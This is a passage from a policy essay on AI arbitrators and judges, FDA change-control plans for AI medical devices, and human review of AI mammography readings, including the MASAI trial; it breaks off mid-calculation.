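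AI already does well at some of the advocacy that Volokh imagined. Lawfare describes a replay of the oral argument in *TikTok v. Garland*, in which a model's first answer made arguments that the government's lawyer had developed only after a judge pressed him. But the model did badly when a question contained an invented holding.

Persuasion also depends on who is reading. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that several models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They averaged 72% for factual correctness and under 40% for legal reasoning, yet the best answers could look professionally drafted to non-experts. Newer models would probably score higher. Still, a test of persuasion can separate a correct opinion from one that merely sounds correct only if the graders can tell the difference, so Volokh's use of experts helps only while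 they can spot the errors.

### The Martian and the syntax monster

The legal scholar Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, assumes that AI will eventually predict a good judge's decisions perfectly, but still objects to AI judges. The first of the two imaginary creatures in his argument is a Martian, a brilliant physicist borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In a universe where physical laws determine everything, the Martian could predict the closing price on Wall Street by tracking particles, without thinking about buyers or sellers. Afrouzi makes him a judge who calculates what marks a human judge's printer would have put on the page and issues those marks as his decision.

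The syntax monster is an imaginary being in a universe where statistical patterns in existing texts determine every future text. It treats the parties' filings as strings of characters and works out, word for word, what the human judge would have written.

Suppose each of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, as the human judge would have done, and Tom asks why. The Martian can truthfully answer only that certain particles were in certain places, and the monster only that certain characters tend to follow others. Neither has told Tom why he *ought* to pay, and Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably walk away laughing. The written opinion contains the same legal reasons the human judge would have given, but they are part of the prediction and weren't the basis for it.

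Afrouzi argues that human decisions can easily rest, at least in part, on a norm such as a rule or a precedent, while AI decisions never do, because AI works by correlation. In Afrouzi's view, a decision that rests on no norm is undesirable. This standard is deliberately low. A judge who says "there is a rule, and I must follow it" meets it, even if the rule is foolish. An economist's market forecast doesn't have to meet it, so the monster could replace the economist without this loss.

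Volokh would accept reasons that support an AI judge's decision, even if they didn't produce it. Afrouzi replies that in many cases nobody knows the right outcome beforehand, and an outcome is right partly because it came from a process that people could defend in advance. A human judge could supply such a process by reconsidering the whole case, but then she would have decided it herself.

That leaves the American Arbitration Association (AAA) in an awkward position. An arbitrator who thinks the case through afresh gives the award a proper basis but presumably loses much of the saving. Signing the draft unread gives the award no such basis, and the rules don't say how much rethinking is enough. A supporter writing in the AAA's *The AI Arbitrator* expects arbitrators to be especially vigilant because they are taking part in an important experiment. Perhaps they will be, but people tire of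 checking drafts that are usually right, and the sense of taking part in an experiment will fade after many cases.

### Whether Afrouzi's premise will last

Afrouzi maintains that no AI, past, present or future, escapes this critique, but the claim covers only systems that broadly follow the path of today's data-driven computing. On this account, a machine that did decide on the basis of norms would be fictional, and we would call it by another name. The conclusion therefore holds largely by definition, and it doesn't help a legislator who has to decide which kind of machine a vendor is selling.

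According to Afrouzi, an AI that seems to decide is really predicting what humans would do or approve of. That fairly describes a model trained only to continue human text. But developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing a test, such as getting a mathematical answer right, whether or not a human would have answered that way. Predicting what people would do therefore doesn't fully explain how such a model works, though this doesn't show that the model acts on reasons.

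One of Afrouzi's own examples is harder for the argument to handle. A moderation program predicts whether people would see a post as hate speech, then applies a rule that says to flag hate speech. It flags a post because the post looks like hate speech and there is a rule against that, an explanation that seems to clear Afrouzi's low bar. Afrouzi might answer, as the article does about traffic lights and breathalyzers, that the demand comes from the law, which merely refers to the device. But a legislature could then enact that whoever an AI judge finds liable must pay, and by the same reasoning the AI judge would be only a device that the law refers to, like a breathalyzer.

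Juries are another difficulty for the argument, because they decide serious cases without giving reasons. Afrouzi calls this objection powerful and tentatively suggests that only questions of law need a normative basis. If so, the argument may still allow AI to find facts, which is a large part of deciding who owes what in a construction dispute.

Afrouzi also rejects the argument that human judges are in the same position because their brains run on chemistry. In Afrouzi's view, reasoning happens at a higher level than neurons and doesn't reduce to them. The thought experiment can stipulate whether the monster has anything comparable, but it can't settle whether a real large model has it above the level of its arithmetic. Afrouzi's objection is principled, since it would hold even if the AI were perfectly accurate, but it rests on a factual claim about the technology and would fail if that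 claim proved false.

### What human judges explain

The legal scholar Eric Posner raised a related worry in an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He said it isn't clear that the reasons an AI gives are what drove its decision. Courtney Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that the reasons conscientious human judges give often aren't what drove their decisions either. Cox attributes this to *normative uncertainty*, or being unsure what one ought to do even when all the facts are known.

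Suppose a judge is 60% confident that the law favors a landlord and 40% confident that it favors the tenant. If she wrongly rules against the landlord, he loses a month's rent. If she wrongly rules against the tenant, the tenant loses her home, which the judge considers ten times as bad. Ruling for the tenant has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and ruling for the landlord has an expected harm of 0.4 × 10 = 4. So she rules for the tenant and writes an opinion defending the tenant's reading of the law. The opinion may be sound, but it omits that she thought this reading was probably wrong.

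If Cox is right, an AI's failure to disclose its real reasons is a poor argument for preferring human judges. Afrouzi's argument mostly still holds, because a human judge's unstated reasons are still about what she ought to do, which is all Afrouzi requires.

Cox is equally critical of the view that we should simply take the better decision, whether it comes from a human or a machine. Someone has to tell the machine what "better" means, and designers usually have to pick an objective in advance, even when they aren't sure which is right. In the example, a program that always adopts the most persuasive argument might side with the landlord every time, regardless of the stakes. It would also settle the question for thousands of tenants at once, whereas judges can reconsider it case by case. Cox thinks broad rules suit self-driving cars, which have no time to deliberate, better than courts,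 which exist partly to confront hard cases. Some engineers are trying to build machines that remain uncertain about their objectives, so this problem may also depend partly on how the machines are designed.

In experiments, too, it is hard to say what counts as better. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Sympathy did influence the judges, but only marginally, and only about eight of them saw each version if the versions were evenly distributed. In another experiment Posner described, about which jurisdiction's law applied, the AI models followed the rules consistently and without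 mistakes, while the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

GPT-4o made fewer errors than the judges. Yet Posner and Saran, in a passage quoted by the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because following a rule sometimes produces a bad outcome. They also note that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as law students had, and conclude that it is a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges too. Someone who thinks sympathy has no place in a war crimes appeal could accept all the data and still prefer the students. That disagreement is about what judges should do, so a larger experiment wouldn't resolve it.

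### Consent, accountability and legitimacy

Volokh's contest would not measure whether the loser agreed to an AI judge. The AAA's program relies on the parties' consent, but they can give it in a contract signed long before any dispute. The AAA expects to extend the program to consumer and employment cases, where the weaker party often has little choice about the contract. In court, a defendant doesn't consent to the judge, so an AI judge there would have to get its authority from the law.

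The AAA also says that accountability "stays human", but under its rules neither the AAA nor the arbitrator is liable for anything connected with the case, and the parties agree not to call either to testify. After issuing the award, the arbitrator can correct only clerical and calculation errors. Courts can overturn an award for misconduct, bias or excess of power, but the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubts one hallucinated citation would be enough. Human arbitrators had similar protection before AI, so the program has not made them much less accountable. But because the loser has so little recourse, it matters a great deal that the person who signed the award actually decided the case.

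I think the best principled objection is Posner's remark about close calls. He would rather have a human than a language model "flip the coin" in these cases, because people could then argue about the choice. His objection doesn't depend on a theory of how models reason. When equally persuasive opinions support opposite results, Volokh's test provides no way to choose between them, and the loser is bound only by the authority of whoever did choose. Volokh's concession about constitutional change leaves room for the public to give an AI that authority, but a high score in a contest would not confer it.

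### What a ban should say

In January 2026, California's Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. Lawmakers could defend such a ban on several grounds, each of which would stop applying under different conditions.

| Objection to an AI decision-maker | Kind | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| It gets the law or the facts wrong | Flaw-based | A low enough error rate on comparable disputes |
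| It can't assess live witnesses | Flaw-based | Tests against human fact-finders |
| Its decisions don't rest on norms | Principled, with a factual premise | Evidence about how the system decides |
| Nobody answers for the decision | Principled | A person or body that does answer for it |
| The loser never accepted its authority | Principled | Real consent, or a law conferring authority |

A ban justified by AI's errors should state what evidence would lift it. That would make it a *conditional rule*, one whose requirements change when a stated, measurable event occurs. For example, the ban might end for construction disputes decided on documents once expert reviewers had shown that fewer than 1% of the program's drafts contained a serious legal error before any human edited them. If reviewers find no serious errors in a random sample of *n* drafts, they can be about 95% confident that the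 true rate is below 3/*n*, so they would need around 300 drafts without a serious error. A legislature might choose a looser limit if human arbitrators turned out to make serious errors at a rate above 1%.

A ban that rests on principle should state the principle, for instance that the losing party is entitled to a decision by a person who can answer for it, and should leave out error rates. If the preamble cites hallucinations, a vendor with a good accuracy study can argue that the reason for the law is gone, and the law's supporters will have to explain that they had a different reason. The Polish exam study invites this confusion because it reports the models' scores and then objects that models lack empathy and ethical responsibility, which higher scores wouldn't fix. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* likewise mentioned hallucinated citations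 alongside accountability and legitimacy. Lawmakers who object on both grounds can write two provisions and let one expire without the other. A ban based on Afrouzi's argument should also state its premise about how AI decides, so that someone can check whether the premise still holds.

Banning AI judges on principle also means that some people will wait longer or pay more for a decision. Afrouzi answers that courts are slow because governments underfund them, and that governments could choose to fund them better. That's true, but if a legislature bans AI judges and doesn't hire more human ones, the delay and expense will fall on people with small claims.

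A ban based on principle will get harder to enforce as the software improves. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing side accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case, but a federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. A Canadian decision set aside an award for relying too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when there are no hallucinations to reveal it. One remedy would be to keep the AI's draft and show it to the parties with the final award. The AAA's program already produces both documents, but the parties receive only the final award.

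## US approval of medical software that changes after sale

US medical device law already has a conditional rule much like the one suggested above for arbitration. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes an AI device, it can also authorize a list of future changes and the tests each must pass. The manufacturer can then release those changes without asking the agency again, provided they pass. The FDA calls this a *predetermined change control plan*. It corrects device law's old assumption that a product stays as it was when the regulator examined it.

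### A law written for finished products

Software is a medical device under US law if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions. By June 2026 the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo process. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

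In each process, the FDA judges the device at one moment. If the manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to file a new submission. That is a modest burden for the maker of a steel implant, but a company whose software finds tumors on scans may want to retrain it whenever it gets new images. If the company had a better version every three months and each submission took six, hospitals would always be two versions behind. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that such bottlenecks could keep useful improvements from patients.

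But dropping the reviews altogether would have meant trusting the software too soon. Retraining can raise a program's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some patients, such as those at hospitals with older scanners, and the reviews were meant to catch this.

### From proposal to statute

The FDA described the problem in an April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The paper distinguished *locked* algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, from *adaptive* ones, which keep learning after sale. Nearly all the AI devices the FDA had authorized were locked. The agency proposed that manufacturers describe the changes they expected to make and how they would control them, but warned that it might need new powers to fully carry out the proposal.

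In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets a manufacturer change a device without a new submission if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorized. The section covers all devices, not only those that use AI. FDA slides describe it as "self-executing", meaning that manufacturers could submit plans without waiting for further regulations.

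Section 515C also requires a device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't sell a weak product by promising to fix it later. When a manufacturer claims that a new product is equivalent to an existing one, it must compare the new product with the version the FDA examined, not a version altered under a plan. Otherwise, unreviewed changes could accumulate as each new product was compared with the last altered one.

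The FDA published draft advice on these plans in 2023 and a final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024. It reissued the guidance in August 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by two lawyers, Brown and Szewczyk (2025), describes the same structure and limits. The guidance requires every planned change to stay within the device's intended use, which makes it narrower than some of the ideas in the 2019 paper. That paper's list of possible modifications included turning an aid to diagnosis into a source of definitive diagnoses.

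### What goes into a plan

A plan has three parts. The first, the *description of modifications*, lists each change the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA wants a short list of specific, testable changes, such as retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving results for a group of patients the device already covers. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same update.

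The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four things:

- **Data:** where new cases will come from, how experts will establish the right answer for each, and how the company will keep test cases away from the people developing the software.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining.
- **Testing:** what the company will measure, and what result the update must achieve.
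- **Release:** how the company will install the update, tell users about it, watch for problems and, if necessary, restore the old version.

If an update fails its test, the company must record the failure and not release the update. However, as Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change*, the company can test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This is sensible if, say, someone loaded the wrong files. But if a bad update has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, a company that found an excuse to run five independent tests would have a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, chance of passing at least one.

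The third part, the *impact assessment*, compares the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients. It also covers the combined effects of the changes, since two updates that are harmless alone might interact badly.

A manufacturer still needs a new submission for a change that isn't in the plan, and usually for one that is in the plan but departs from the protocol. In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different standard for judging the right answer, so it must go back to the agency. A company must also go back to change the plan itself or, with rare exceptions, the conditions and patients the device is for. If it releases a significant change outside its plan, the FDA may seize the product or seek an injunction. A company can decide not to make a planned change, so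 the plan doesn't guarantee that patients will get the improvement.

### An alarm for intensive care

One hypothetical device in the guidance's appendix monitors the heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen of intensive care patients, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained version's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, must not fall more than a set margin below that of the original device.

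The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points, so the company must show that the new version detects at least 87%. In a test on 2,000 real episodes, the new version detects 89.5%. Treating the original's 90% as exactly known, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is

0.895 − 1.645 × √(0.895 × 0.105 / 2,000) ≈ 0.884

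or 88.4%, and the update passes. With only 200 episodes the limit would be 85.9%, and the same score would fail because the company couldn't rule out a serious decline. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the company updates the labeling, tells users and releases the new version without a submission.

The FDA asks companies to compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. If a company had to compare each version only with the one before, five updates could each lower sensitivity by three percentage points, taking it from 90% to 75% without failing a test.

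Suppose the company retrains the software and finds that it can predict instability before it begins, without losing sensitivity or raising more false alarms. That could save lives, but the company needs a new submission before it can make the claim, because the plan includes no method for testing predictions. Such a method is hard to design. If a nurse responds to an early warning and the patient stays stable, the record may not show whether the warning prevented a crisis or was false.

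Other examples in the appendix draw the line in similar places.

| Hypothetical device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software for primary care | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Using heat-sensing cameras, or advising patients directly |
| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes, or working with more X-ray machines | Also looking for a collapsed lung |
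| Imaging system that highlights possible cancers | Working faster with no loss of accuracy | Use on a patient population outside the original one |

Manufacturers have begun to use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly identifies). The company could not use any patient's data for both training and testing, and it had to check that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

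### Devices that keep learning

In all these examples, the company makes a new version, tests it and releases it, and the software then stays the same until the next release. A continuously learning device would instead change while in use, perhaps differently in each hospital. The guidance allows for automatic updates in principle and suggests that companies limit how far the software can change.

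In November 2024, FDA official Jessica Paulsen said the agency had not authorized any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. The FDA doesn't appear to have announced one since, and the Congressional Research Service's June 2026 overview mentions none.

The law firm King & Spalding doubts that the guidance really supports such devices. Its *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) points out that the manufacturer must verify and validate the entire device for every modification. A device that changed daily would have to do this automatically, and a company could spend heavily on the necessary technology and still not get the FDA's agreement.

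I think the FDA is right to be cautious about software that changes after sale. An alarm that learned from nurses' reactions might learn to stay quiet in cases that tired nurses often ignore. After a year, two hospitals that bought the same alarm could have different versions of it, and no one would have tested either version.

But a fixed program can also become less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients, a problem known as *performance drift*. A manufacturer can list drift in its plan as a trigger for retraining, provided someone is measuring it.

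### Few plans and early recalls

Most AI medical devices don't have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them for 28 of 168 devices authorized in 2024, or 16.7%. The second study counted far fewer devices for 2024 than the first averaged per year, which may explain much of the gap.

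Dabek and colleagues couldn't identify what was holding manufacturers back. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that they found companies with different amounts of experience had gotten plans authorized. Timing may be part of the reason, since the final guidance arrived near the end of the second of the three years. Another obstacle, according to Baumhardt, is that a company can't add its first plan through the Special 510(k), a submission type meant for changes to its own device. Some AI devices may also not need significant updates.

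*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming evidence.

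Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 43 of 903 devices. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. The gap shrank when the researchers accounted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with large uncertainty. Many of the recalls may also have had causes other than the AI. Only 2.1% of standalone programs had been recalled, compared with 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, and the most common problem reported for recalled devices was that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected.

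Neither study measured drift, a slow loss of accuracy. A recall happens only after someone notices a fault, and drift is easy to miss. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Congress has since told the agency to report whether it needs new powers to monitor these devices.

Weak evidence for the original device limits what a plan can achieve. A company that compares its update with the original learns whether the software has got worse, but not whether the original helped patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that the 510(k) process lets gaps in evidence pass from one product to the next. Plans were designed to prevent delays to improvements, and they do little for patients whose device was never properly tested.

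### Software built on language models

A device built on a general-purpose language model fits this system badly. Even without updates, it may give different answers to the same question, so it may not be "locked" in the sense of the 2019 paper. It can also hallucinate. A company that builds on another firm's model may not know exactly what has changed when that firm releases a new one. The new model could change every answer the device gives, which is hard to describe as a short list of specific modifications. The FDA has nonetheless said it is open to considering plans for changes that involve generative AI, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025).

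The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI. In March the FDA had given a patient-facing application from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review but does not permit the company to sell the product.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA announced a discussion paper on such devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). One idea under discussion is to judge them by "competency", somewhat as one would judge a clinician. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers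 and companies sent in hundreds of comments. Groups representing providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers know the products best, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026).

The FDA may already be allowing some of these products onto the market before it has settled the rules. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes an arrangement under which companies can provide medical AI to patients first and prove its safety later. That would reverse the order in section 515C, which lets a company improve a device after sale only if the device was safe and effective to begin with. Whether this is premature trust depends on how closely early patients are monitored and how quickly the FDA can withdraw a product.

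Other medical software needs no authorization. In 2016 Congress excluded some *clinical decision support* software from the definition of a device. The exclusion covers software that gives recommendations to a health professional, if the professional can independently review the basis for them and the software meets certain other conditions. In 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on such software, and the Congressional Research Service describes the agency's recent approach as "somewhat deregulatory".

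A vendor whose product qualifies for the exclusion needs neither authorization nor a plan, and can replace the underlying model overnight. The exclusion relies on clinicians to catch mistakes, which assumes they have the time and skill to check. It also assumes the reasons the software displays are a good guide to its recommendation, an assumption Eric Posner questioned in the case of AI judges. A doctor can check whether those reasons are medically sound, but a persuasive explanation could make a bad recommendation harder to reject.

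### Improvements nobody planned

One objection to change control plans is that they cover only the improvements a manufacturer foresaw. The manufacturer usually lists its planned changes before doctors have used the device much, so it has to guess what they will want. The FDA prefers short, specific lists, so the manufacturer has little room to include extra changes in case it guesses wrong.

One reply is that unforeseen changes most need outside review, because nobody has yet worked out how to test them. For example, if the intensive-care alarm began warning about future problems, it would change what nurses do and create a new kind of error that the old tests couldn't measure.

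But an unforeseen change isn't always risky. Another device in the appendix helps staff take ultrasound images of the shoulder in adults and children. The company retrains the device and wants to advertise better results for some of the children it already covers. The company needs a new submission because it didn't list that change, even though the device's purpose is the same and the company already has ways to measure accuracy.

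A rough calculation shows why the two cases differ. Suppose an update, if it works, would prevent ten injuries a month, and review would delay it by six months. Let *q* be the chance that the update is harmful and *H* the number of injuries a harmful update would cause before anyone stopped it. If review catches every harmful update, it prevents more injuries than it causes when

q · H > (1 − q) · 60

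For a new kind of prediction, *q* might be 30%, and review is worthwhile if a bad update would injure more than 140 people. For a routine improvement, *q* might be 5%, and the threshold rises to 1,140 people. These numbers are invented, but the chance of harm depends more on whether the device does something new than on whether the company predicted the change.

I would therefore keep full review for new uses and let a plan cover unlisted improvements to an existing use if they pass the tests already in the protocol. The guidance leaves some room for this, since under it, more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. Companies would be evaluating more of their own changes, so outsiders should be able to see the tests, but Dabek and colleagues found that 17% of the authorized plans had no publicly reported modification protocol.

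## Human review of AI readings of medical images

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped found the branch of AI that learns to interpret medical scans from examples, told a conference in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now". He compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better than people within five years, or ten at most.

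Hospitals kept training radiologists despite Hinton's advice to stop. Many insurers and screening programmes also require a doctor to read each image, however good the software is. Hinton assumed that AI's faults would soon be fixed, but a permanent requirement for a human reader would still apply if they were.

### A decade after the forecast

The ten years have passed, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has risen by about 10%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Their caseload grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, and a fifth of those had been open for more than 60 days.

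Hinton was more accurate about the software. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a program that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists at reading mammograms (breast X-rays). But most programs look for one condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for an ordinary day's work. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, makes this point and adds that diagnosis takes only about a third of a radiologist's time.

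In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* summarizes the interview). In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said that cheaper reading had led doctors to order more scans, and that he hadn't known much about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't particularly like people and did nothing but interpret scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones.

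Hinton may turn out to be right about what AI will be able to do, but his advice to stop training radiologists would still have been bad. Gans argues that Hinton was an expert on what AI would be able to do, but whether that advice was good also depended on how many scans doctors would order and what other work radiologists do.

As a rough calculation, suppose US hospitals had followed the advice and admitted no new radiology trainees from 2017. Training takes at least five years, so the gap would not have shown until 2022. At about 1,200 trainees a year, five classes would be missing by now, or 6,000 doctors, which is 16% of the 38,306 radiologists practising in 2022, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. If hospitals then reopened their programmes in 2027, the first new radiologists would qualify in 2032, when ten classes would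 be missing. If the forecast had been right and hospitals had ignored it, thousands of well-paid doctors would have had to spend more of their time on the two-thirds of the job that isn't diagnosis. Stopping training would have been a harmful case of premature trust, because it takes so long to undo.

The growth in the number of radiologists doesn't prove that AI still needs them to check its readings. Medicare and Medicaid, the big US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final read. A rule like that would keep radiologists in work even if the software were perfect. We would need a trial to find out whether the human reader helps patients.

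### The MASAI trial

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for regular mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one, which is called double reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to double reading or to reading with AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) give the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

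In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, about nine in ten of the total, and two read each one that scored 10.

The researchers then waited two years to count *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. Some have grown since the mammogram, and the readers missed others. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening.

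| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do. They found 29% more cancers, with no higher rate of false alarms among healthy women.

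The main aim was to show that AI support didn't lead to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI support no worse than double reading if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The rate in the AI group was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support met that standard. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the fall was not statistically significant, so the result isn't evidence that AI support reduces interval cancers.

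Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 338 / (338 + 82). It therefore rises whenever screening finds more cancers, whether or not finding them does any good. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 were probably tumours that a later screening would have found, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused any harm. The panel is optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, but longer follow-up would settle whether finding them helped.

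MASAI is good evidence that AI can replace the second reader for most mammograms, at least with this program and in a country with experienced readers. The trial did not test whether AI could also replace the remaining human reader, because at least one person read every woman's mammogram.

### Rules that require two readers

According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, European guidelines recommend double reading, but a shortage of breast radiologists makes it hard to sustain in several countries. Many programmes require two independent radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that Germany's is one of them. In other countries, such as South Korea and the United States, one reader is normal.

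The two-reader rule was a response to a human fault. One person working through hundreds of mostly normal images will miss things, and a second catches some of them. Even so, German screening found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Because the rule requires two doctors and not a particular result, a programme that has to follow it can't adopt MASAI's method even if it would find more cancers.

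In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those without it, and recalled about the same share of women (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). This wasn't a randomized trial, but the improvement was similar to MASAI's. However, as long as two radiologists must read every image, Germany can find the extra cancers but will miss out on most of the saving in labour.

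Sweden has moved faster. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, says that many Swedish regions have already begun using the method and that it takes little more than connecting the software to existing systems. Denmark introduced AI without waiting for MASAI's final results and cut its radiologists' reading by a third, and the number of cancers found rose. Britain also has two people read each mammogram, and in February 2025 its government announced a trial with nearly 700,000 women to see whether AI could replace one of the two readers.

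A *performance standard*, which sets a result and leaves the method open, would have spared these countries some of the trouble. It might require a screening programme to find a given share of cancers and recall no more than a given share of healthy women, whether it used two readers, one reader and AI, or another method. But interval cancers take two years to appear, so a programme that fell below the standard could go on missing cancers for a long time before anyone knew. Counting readers is a cruder check, but an inspector can do it immediately.

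### When a reviewer makes things worse

A doctor working with an AI may do worse than the better of the two would alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task and found that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) highlight the result that matters most for rules about human review, which is that combining the two lowered performance where the AI was better than the humans and raised it where the humans were better. The losses were in tasks where people had to decide something, such as whether a picture is genuine, while tasks where people created something showed gains.

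Humans working with AI usually did better than humans working alone, so a hospital without AI would gain by giving it to its doctors. But a hospital that already has an AI better than its doctors might do worse if they check its readings.

A little arithmetic explains how. The break-even calculation for AI scribes left out the damage a reviewer can do by overruling the AI when it's right. Let the AI be wrong in a fraction *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

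e · c > (1 − e) · s

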